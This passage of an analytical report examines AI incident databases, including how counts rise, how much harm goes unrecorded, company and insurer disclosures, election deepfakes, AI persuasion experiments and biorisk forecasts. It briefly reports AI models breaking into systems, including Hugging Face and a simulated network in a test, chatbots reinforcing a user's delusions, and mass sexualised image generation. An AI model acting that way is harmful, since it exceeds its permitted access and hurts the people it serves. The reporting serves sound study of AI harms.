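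Going by its entry numbers, the database added 108 entries, regardless of when the events happened, between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 between February and April, and 148 between May and July. The increase of about a third in the last period includes entries from the search through Kosovo's newspapers, which produced 15 in all, six of them about events from 2025.

### Compared with when?

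The Observatory recorded 158 loss-of-control incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, a rise of 94%. In late August several news outlets correctly reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month. But June was a quiet month, averaging 5.3 incidents a day, about half the rate at the previous peak in March.

The Hindustan Times quotes the Observatory as putting the rate for the 30 days to 7 August at 11.3 incidents a day, "above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March". The new peak is about 8% higher. The rate for calendar July was 9.9 a day, slightly below the March peak.

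The August rate was more than five times the 2.0 a day recorded in the first month of data, from October to November 2025. A writer could use accurate figures to alarm readers by starting from June, reassure them by starting from March, or show steady growth by starting from October. Using all three baselines is most informative because together they show a steep rise over the winter, a fall by June and a return in the summer to slightly above the old peak.

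Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether the winter rise only reflected more talk about AI. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months they studied, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI can't easily explain the whole increase. The researchers leave open whether AI systems misbehaved more often, people used agents more, or users got better at posting convincing evidence.

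### What kinds of harm the records contain

Of the 346 AI incidents from 2025 that Cybernews classified, 204 (59%) involved a deepfake, fraud or both. Deepfakes appeared in 179 incidents and fraud in 132, with 107 involving both. The victims of impersonation included a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 to scammers imitating her daughter's voice, and a British widow who lost about £500,000 to a scammer posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

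Atherton's groups for the entries added between May and July 2026 show more variety:

| Kind of incident | Entries | Example, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | An Ontario woman lost $14,000 to a fake MrBeast cryptocurrency offer |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake videos showed Kosovo's diaspora voters at airports |
| Errors in legal, official and journalistic work | 19 | British prosecutors filed false citations in two extradition appeals |
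| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away |
| Fake sexual images and sexual abuse | 12 | Tasmanian students made pornographic images of classmates |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | A fake photograph misled officials searching for an escaped wolf in South Korea |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | A chatbot reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt |
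| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face |
| Public bodies and civil rights | 8 | Failed face checks cut off access to social grants in South Africa |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Landlords used shared software to set rents |

Scams make up 18% of this batch, compared with 38% of Cybernews's incidents for 2025. The two analysts defined their categories differently, and Atherton's batch contains whatever the editors happened to be researching, including many old robotaxi cases, so the lower share doesn't mean that fraud has halved.

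The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the proportion of recorded incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025. The proportion that people caused on purpose rose every year. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents. In an earlier version of the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation.

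Booth, using MIT's classification, reports that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination both fell in 2025. Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation software appeared in the most incidents. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined.

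All these percentages give each entry the same weight, although the entries differ enormously in size. The case of the Tasmanian students counts as one entry. A Taiwanese gang used AI to change its members' voices and took more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 people, and the OECD's monitor lists this as a single incident. The AI Incident Database also has just one entry for a company's automated moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 users.

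The problem is worst for fake sexual images. From late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualise photographs of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image tools. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour, which is several times the total number of entries in the AI Incident Database. Readers cannot tell how common this harm has become from the 12 entries in Atherton's table or from its share of any total.

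It is also hard to establish whether chatbots caused the deaths linked to them. Cybernews found 37 incidents of violent or unsafe content in 2025. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that had allegedly deepened his distress. OpenAI denies that its chatbot contributed to his death. The incidents of this type in Atherton's batch are also mostly allegations, including a claim that ChatGPT helped the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University to plan it. A fraud that depends on a cloned voice usually couldn't have happened in the same way without AI, but investigating a suicide means asking what a distressed person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently or hadn't existed, which can't be determined from a news report.

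### Did the warnings point at the right harms?

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' most common worry was false information such as deepfakes. Deepfakes went on to dominate the incident records, though mainly as a tool for stealing money. The researchers' second most common worry was the manipulation of public opinion. The incident databases also contain many political fakes, but an entry shows only that a fake circulated, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

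Warnings of catastrophe hardly overlap with the recorded incidents. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave some of their highest probabilities of catastrophe to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. In Atherton's list, 11 of the 148 entries fall under agents or cybersecurity, and several of those describe tests or modest thefts. The experts may still be right, since a short record can easily miss a rare disaster.

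There is little evidence that forecasters overlooked fake sexual images and chatbot-related suicides. Survey questions covered broad scenarios, and a respondent who ticked "false information such as deepfakes" may or may not have been thinking of sexual images made by a teenager's classmates. The best-known forecasts, however, were about outcomes such as millions of deaths, and the personal tragedies recorded so far are too few to count towards those.

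Williams and Scurrell argue that one reason developers might miss such harms is that they test general-purpose AI on the assumption that the user is a typical adult. They therefore fail to notice how the same answer might affect a ten-year-old, a lonely teenager or a pensioner. The paper's examples fit this argument, including a voice assistant that told a child to touch a coin to a live plug and voice-cloning fraud against the elderly. But they were chosen to illustrate it, and many of the most common incidents don't fit. For example, the finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues was presumably a typical adult.

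A more basic reason for the mismatch is that much recorded harm doesn't involve especially capable AI, while the forecasts mostly concern what more advanced systems will be able to do. The databases include many cases of delivery robots hitting bus shelters, harm from rent-setting software, faulty face matches and police officers abusing licence-plate readers. The harm in these cases came from where people installed a system, how much they trusted it or what they wanted it for. A better model would have prevented some of it, such as a robot's collision with a glass shelter it failed to detect, but not the abuse of licence-plate readers.

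Still, capability clearly matters for some kinds of harm. Booth notes that deepfake incidents multiplied as the fakes became better and easier to make. According to MIT, the share of incidents caused by AI that wasn't capable or robust enough fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share in which people used AI to cause harm deliberately rose.

The databases can't show how strongly capability is linked to harm, because they often don't identify the AI system involved. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, the developer is unknown. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, news reports name Meta but rarely name the tool that made the fake. The entry would therefore look the same whether the scammer used the most capable model on the market or a free program from three years earlier.

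## How much harm do the records miss, and does a rising count mean rising harm?

A count of AI incidents can rise because AI is doing more harm, because a larger share of the harm is being recorded, or because a database includes events that harmed nobody. Nobody knows how much harm goes unrecorded, but following one harm towards a database shows how the amount could be very large.

### From harm to database entry

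Suppose a company uses AI software to screen job applications, and an update makes the software reject 200 qualified people because they once took time off to look after a child. Somebody has to notice this before it can be recorded, but each applicant gets an ordinary rejection letter and has no way of knowing that the others were rejected for the same reason.

An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may not link it to AI, because the decision letter doesn't mention software. Professional claims handlers also struggle to identify AI's role. *AI Risk*, an article by the German insurer Allianz, describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

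A company's own engineers are the most likely to find a fault in its AI system, and they can fix it without telling anyone outside. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyses 202 privacy and ethical incidents, concludes that AI developers and users report too few such incidents.

If an applicant goes to a newspaper, its editor may not think one rejected application is a story. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that databases built on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over harm that is slow or thinly spread. Even if an article is published, a database's editors still have to notice it. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), deepfake scams are common among its new entries because they are prominent in the news. If the 200 rejections do reach a database, they will probably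 become a single entry.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every harm has to get past all five of these obstacles, and that half of the harms that reach each obstacle get past it. About 3% of harms then reach the database. If people become a little more alert to AI and that share rises from half to 60%, nearly 8% reach it, so the count grows 2.5-fold with no change in the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database's count grew 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that modest improvements in reporting could account for a rise of that size.

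Reporting systems in some industries miss far fewer events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, so air traffic staff may report a strike that the pilot didn't. AI has no comparable reporting systems, and even if it had them, they might capture less than 91% of harmful events, because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than an unfair rejection letter.

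### What companies tell their investors

Companies know about some failures that journalists don't, so their official reports might fill gaps in the news. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, October 2026) checked whether US companies' reports to investors mention AI incidents that are already public.

They started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could confidently link to a publicly traded US company. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half. For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the following 12 months, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

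| Most specific disclosure in the company's filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| None of these | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to have cost them money or led to court cases. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company.

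The main result looks solid. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in full and found no disclosure that their searches had missed. With a sample of 40, though, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. The three legal cases are less certain, because a second reviewer put each in a different category.

Companies didn't necessarily hide the 303 incidents. They have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading image in Google's search results is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Companies may also have discussed an incident on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study didn't search. Chincholikar and Chawla don't claim that any company broke the law.

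The study also doesn't measure the undercount, since all 307 incidents were already in a public database. A fault that a company quietly fixed and no journalist discovered would be missing from the study too. The result does show that a researcher can't use company filings to reconstruct even the public incidents, so the filings are unlikely to reveal many incidents that aren't public.

Filings are especially poor at revealing harm to the public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied 1,901 incidents and found that in half of them the company involved had not warned investors about that general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next report. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, such as through disinformation or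 the concentration of power. The researchers attribute this difference to companies disclosing what could cost them money. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

### What an insurer sees

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on press coverage. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, published *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. According to IT-Online, the report found that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data. Allianz Commercial is tracking some claims worth millions of euros, including accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles. It thinks such cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million.

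Even so, Michael Daum, who heads the company's work on AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". One reason is that insurers may record losses involving AI under other types of insurance. If a thief uses a cloned voice to trick an accounts clerk into making a payment, the insurer may record the loss under crime insurance. It may record an AI-assisted break-in under cyber insurance. The insurer knows about both losses but doesn't include them in its total for AI.

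This is a good reason to think the confirmed figure is too low, but it doesn't show by how much. As cash.ch notes in its account of the report, nobody knows how large AI-related losses already are. Misfiled losses could be two or fifty times the confirmed ones.

Allianz also has a commercial interest, because businesses that worry about hidden AI losses may buy more insurance. The finding that AI is outside the top 20 doesn't help sell insurance, so it is the more credible part of the report. The warning about hidden losses may well be right too, since an insurer that underestimates its risks charges too little, but outsiders can't check it without the claims data.

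Some of the report's other evidence is of little use for measuring harm done by AI systems. The report cites 22 AI-related class actions that shareholders filed in the US in 2026 up to August, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Many such suits allege that executives exaggerated what their AI can do, which can lose shareholders money even if the AI never harms anyone. AI also rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's yearly ranking of business risks, but that ranking comes from a survey of 3,338 people, including Allianz's own customers and staff, about their main concerns for the year ahead (Allianz, 2026).

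The report also cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. MIT's tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, so these counts aren't separate evidence of a rise. Late additions probably explain why MIT's 2025 figure is higher than Stanford's 362.

### How counts can overstate harm

A database that misses a great deal of harm can still exaggerate how fast harm is growing. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user towards suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase, but most of them were duplicates or articles about the problem in general. Without those, it had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

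Matches in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were broader accounts of the problem, including a warning from the American Psychological Association.

In early December 2026, the OECD's monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, and it was still duplicating events and merging separate ones. A cyberattack on Canadian government networks appeared twice in the entries for 1 December, once combined with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The software classed the combined entry as an incident because of the test, which harmed nobody. In a new lawsuit, parents from eight US states claim that Google's AI tools for schools are eroding children's critical thinking. The software classed this as an incident too, on the grounds that the case involved "realized harm (or at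 least alleged harm)".

Each entry counts once, however much harm it describes, so a fake photograph that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors adds as much to the total as a chatbot-related suicide. If fake celebrity photographs doubled while deaths halved, the total could go up.

Media attention also affects the count, and the OECD has tried to allow for this by comparing incidents with all news about AI. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. A conference presentation on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the share as stable while the number of incidents rises. Either way, much of the growth in the monitor's count has come with growth in AI news overall.

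AI may have become more harmful even so. A company's stock-market listing can produce thousands of articles about AI without adding any users, which lowers the share of news about incidents. Journalists also lose interest in familiar problems. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some come and go, and others decline. A theme may decline because there is less harm or because the problem is no longer new.

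### Dividing by use

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how often the harm gets into the records. As a formula:

R = E × h × s

Here R is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure, h is harm per unit of exposure and s is the share of harm that reaches the records. To tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, one needs to know h.

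A simple attempt to adjust for growing use is to divide incidents by the number of ChatGPT users. The AI Incident Database has 149 incidents for 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and 362 for 2025, when it had about 800 million. The count more than doubled, but the rate fell by 70%, from about 1.5 incidents per million weekly users to 0.45.

This denominator is very crude. ChatGPT had nothing to do with many of the incidents, such as robotaxi crashes and mistaken face matches, and the victim of a deepfake scam may never have used AI. Someone who asks one question a week also counts the same as someone who runs AI agents all day. The rate for 2025 also depends on which month's user count is chosen. Mengesha and colleagues use 300 million weekly users for January and about 850 million for December, which would give rates of 1.2 and 0.43 incidents per million users.

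Even with a better measure of use, dividing R by E would give harm per user (h) multiplied by the share of harm that reaches the records (s), not h alone. The 70% drop could mean that AI became safer to use, or that newspapers stopped covering the kinds of mishap that were still novel in 2023. If that share had halved, for instance, harm per user would have fallen by only about 40%.

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating harm without relying on news reports:

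1. They estimated from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
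3. OpenAI had also published test results for its successive models. From these, the researchers estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The result was about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Chatbots had become safer, in that the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, but they were doing more harm in total because so many more people were using them.

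These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures about its own products. The 0.15% comes from a single announcement in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years and every company. OpenAI also tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so chatbots may have done better in ordinary ones and the totals may be too high. When the researchers allowed for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

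Still, the estimate for 2025 is millions of bad responses, while the databases record only a handful of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most bad responses presumably don't lead to an injury and newspapers rarely report those that don't. But a change from one recorded case to three would have been a very poor guide to what was happening in the conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but could not classify the trend in either. Attackers don't publish how many people they target, and failed attempts go unreported. Deepfakes and fraud made up more than half of the incidents in Cybernews's analysis of 2025, so the largest group in the records has no reliable rate.

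### Estimating the total from two databases

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. The same reasoning can be applied to two incident databases:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in each database, and m is the number in both. If one database has 400 incidents, the other has 300 and they share 120, the estimate is 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000. Together the databases contain 580 different incidents, so about 420 would be missing from both.

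The formula assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. That is a poor assumption for AI incidents because the databases use similar sources. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the two most prominent collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as drawing mainly on news and trade media. The OECD's monitor also uses news articles.

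Suppose there are really 2,000 harms but newspapers cover only 1,000 of them:

| | Databases draw on all harms | Databases draw only on newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that could enter a database | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents in the first database | 400 | 400 |
| Incidents in the second database | 300 | 300 |
| Expected number in both | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The databases are the same size in both columns, but when they share newspapers as a source, they overlap twice as much and the estimate is half the true total. At best, the formula then estimates how many harms newspapers covered. If both sets of editors prefer big stories, the overlap will be larger and the estimate lower still. With 200 incidents in common, for example, it would be only 600.

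Other errors push the estimate up. If researchers fail to recognise half of the 120 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the formula gives 2,000, which is correct only by coincidence. The estimate will also be too high if the databases concentrate on different countries or languages, because they will share fewer incidents. It would be more informative to compare a news-based database with a source that finds harm in another way, such as hospital records or insurance claims.

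Combining databases can show that each one is incomplete, even without the formula. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three collections and used a language model to help remove OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which only 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. If the screening was accurate, those two databases together miss at least two thirds of the incidents reported in the news.

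### Harm without an incident

Counting incidents misses some harm, however good the reporting is. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from AI companies to measure harms that are very common, such as fake sexual images, or too private and widespread for anyone to report one by one.

Databases that do include such harms can record them awkwardly. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 1 December 2026 for data centres that displace American farmland, use up water and raise farmers' energy costs. These harms have happened gradually and in many places, but the monitor counts them as one incident on one day.

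Lost job opportunities may be a much larger example of harm that the records miss. In an August 2026 update to their research on AI and employment, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is responsible, much of the harm may come from jobs that employers never advertised. A graduate can't point to a vacancy that would have existed without AI, and journalists have no specific event to report.

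Whether AI is responsible is disputed. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a gap between groups of workers doesn't establish its cause. In some of the same occupations, such as software, employers hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which could also have hurt beginners most. Incident databases can't help decide between these explanations, because they wouldn't record the missing jobs either way. Economists have to use employment and hiring data instead, comparing similar workers in firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't.

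## What became of the warnings about elections and biological weapons?

Before 2024, many people warned that AI-generated fakes would disrupt elections and that chatbots would help people make biological weapons. Reviews of the 2024 elections found no election that a deepfake had decided, and nobody has traced an epidemic to an AI-assisted attack. The absence of an epidemic is weaker evidence against the warnings than the election findings are. Billions of people could vote in 2024 alone, so deepfakes had many chances to affect a result, whereas the typical expert gives a large human-caused epidemic less than a 2% chance in a given year, even with very capable AI.

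### The warnings before the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It warned in *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and could set off civil unrest.

IISD reports that the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts who rated how severe each risk was. It did not forecast how likely each risk was. For 2024 alone, misinformation ranked second, behind extreme weather, according to Shepparton News (2024).

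The top category also covered false information from any source. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate category, ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. But CNBC Africa (2024) reported that "AI-derived" misinformation had topped the list. The Forum had encouraged this reading by naming AI as the reason the danger was growing.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes less restrained warnings, including predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a remark that anybody who wasn't worried was not paying attention. The public was worried too. In a Pew survey in autumn 2024, nearly eight times as many Americans expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected them to use it mostly for good ones.

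The Forum's warning, like others that say something "may" happen, can't be scored, but we can check whether anything like the disruption it described happened in the two years to January 2026.

### What the reviews of 2024 found

In 2024, 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote. Schneier and Sanders (2024) concluded in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, a review that Harvard's Ash Center republished, that the feared "death of truth" had not happened, or at least not because of AI. They found many fakes, including celebrity endorsements, images of hurricane damage and videos of candidates, but little sign that these had much effect. Schneier later said that deepfakes "don't seem to have been determinative in any election that we're aware of", according to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024).

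The best-documented case is a robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary. State election officials testified that the call had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024). The high turnout makes a large effect unlikely, though turnout might have been even higher without the call.

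One of the few election results that Schneier and Sanders credit partly to AI involved no deception. Jason Palmer, a fringe candidate, beat Biden in the American Samoa primary after a campaign that used AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video.

Simon and Altay argue that forecasters overestimated AI's effect on elections because they overestimated political persuasion in general. An analysis of 40 field experiments, all older than today's chatbots, found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. If professional campaigns struggle to change votes, a crude fake probably will too. The argument may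 be weaker for primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party.

The Daily Beast adds that hostile governments could always have doctored photographs or hired impersonators, and that cost never stopped them. This is a fair point about intelligence agencies but not about everyone else, because cheap tools matter most to people with small budgets. A political operative, not a foreign state, was behind the New Hampshire robocall.

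### Were the fakes rare, ineffective or impossible to measure?

The claim that deepfakes didn't matter in 2024 can mean that there were few of them, that they had no measurable effect or that nobody could measure their effect. The evidence for each of these meanings is different.

Fakes were rare in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, found about $50,000 worth of AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). Fakes were much more common elsewhere. Although OpenAI's systems rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates, Schneier and Sanders describe political use of the company's tools as widespread.

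Showing that a fake had no measurable effect requires measuring an outcome, such as turnout. The New Hampshire case comes close to that standard, but few others do. Schneier and Sanders say only that it is "unclear" whether fake audio that went viral days before Slovakia's 2023 election had any real effect, which is weaker than finding that it had none. They are similarly unsure about Russian attempts to influence American voters.

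Small effects on elections are almost impossible to detect. Suppose a fake video reaches 5% of voters in a two-candidate race and persuades one in fifty of them to switch sides. This moves 0.1% of all votes and changes the margin by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but a poll of 1,000 people would miss it because the poll's margin of error is about three points.

Some harm comes from false claims that real evidence is fake. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) recounts that in August 2024 Donald Trump falsely accused Kamala Harris of using AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. A count of deepfakes would leave this out because the photographs were real. Nobody knows how many people now dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, and the warnings may have made this easier. The Daily Beast cites a 2024 global survey in which 72% of people said they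 worried every day about being fooled by a deepfake.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-generated political advertisements were no longer rare by 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 of them, worth more than $137 million, and called the total "almost certainly" too low. After the November vote, it put the value at $187 million or more, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

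Many of these advertisements were not meant to look real. One showed Democratic politicians in Greek armour, hiding in a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Others were closer to the deception people had feared. Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a Wisconsin advertisement in which the Democratic candidate Rebecca Cooke appears to make contemptuous remarks about voters that she never made. Only about a quarter of the 220 advertisements disclosed that they used AI.

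The evidence for the KPBS headline's claim that the advertisements "didn't sway voters" is thin. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and political strategists thought the advertisements had made little difference. But a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by six without them. The president's party also usually loses ground in midterm elections, regardless of its advertisements. Researchers could test the effect better by showing an advertisement to randomly chosen voters and comparing them with voters who hadn't seen it.

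Covert uses of AI are even harder to assess. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, but the number of stories doesn't show how many people read or believed them. *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that much of the Trump campaign's use of voter data in 2016 became known only later, and suggests that the most influential uses of AI in the midterms may not be known until 2027 or beyond.

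### AI can persuade people who talk to it

The strongest evidence that AI could still affect elections comes from conversations rather than fake videos. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. Discussions in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted participants' opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI shifted them.

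| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

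The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

AI's main advantage seems to be that it can write a lot quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

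Most of the effect wore off, however. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore do best to hold these conversations shortly before a vote.

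It would also have to get voters to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and acknowledge that such long conversations are hard to arrange outside an experiment. They also measured opinions about policies, not votes.

These findings don't contradict the reviews of 2024, because a short fake video can't answer a voter's objections or supply dozens of claims. But they weaken Simon and Altay's case for doubting that AI will upend future elections. That case rests partly on experiments with older kinds of campaigning, and an AI system that can talk to millions of voters at once differs from an advertisement.

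### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a US Senate subcommittee an unusually specific warning about biological weapons. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in the missing steps in large-scale biological attacks, allowing many more people to carry them out. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do, not that an attack would happen. The period he gave ends in July 2026 at the latest, but he did not put a number on the risk.

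For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the forecasts were conditional on what AI could do by then.

| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
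| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from bypassing AI models' restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies that make DNA check their customers and orders. The legal requirement is far from complete. CSIS says an update to the US government's framework for such checks was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

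Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their original forecast.

A later survey suggests that experts may not raise their forecasts that much in practice. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, after o3 had passed the test. The participants' median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The participants and the exact question were different, and some participants may not have known about o3's result. Even so, people may react less strongly to a new capability than they had predicted they would.

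Their forecast also covers accidental releases from laboratories. An outbreak in 2028 could therefore count as a hit without AI having played any part.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which a test on a computer can't show. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus.

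The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

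The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

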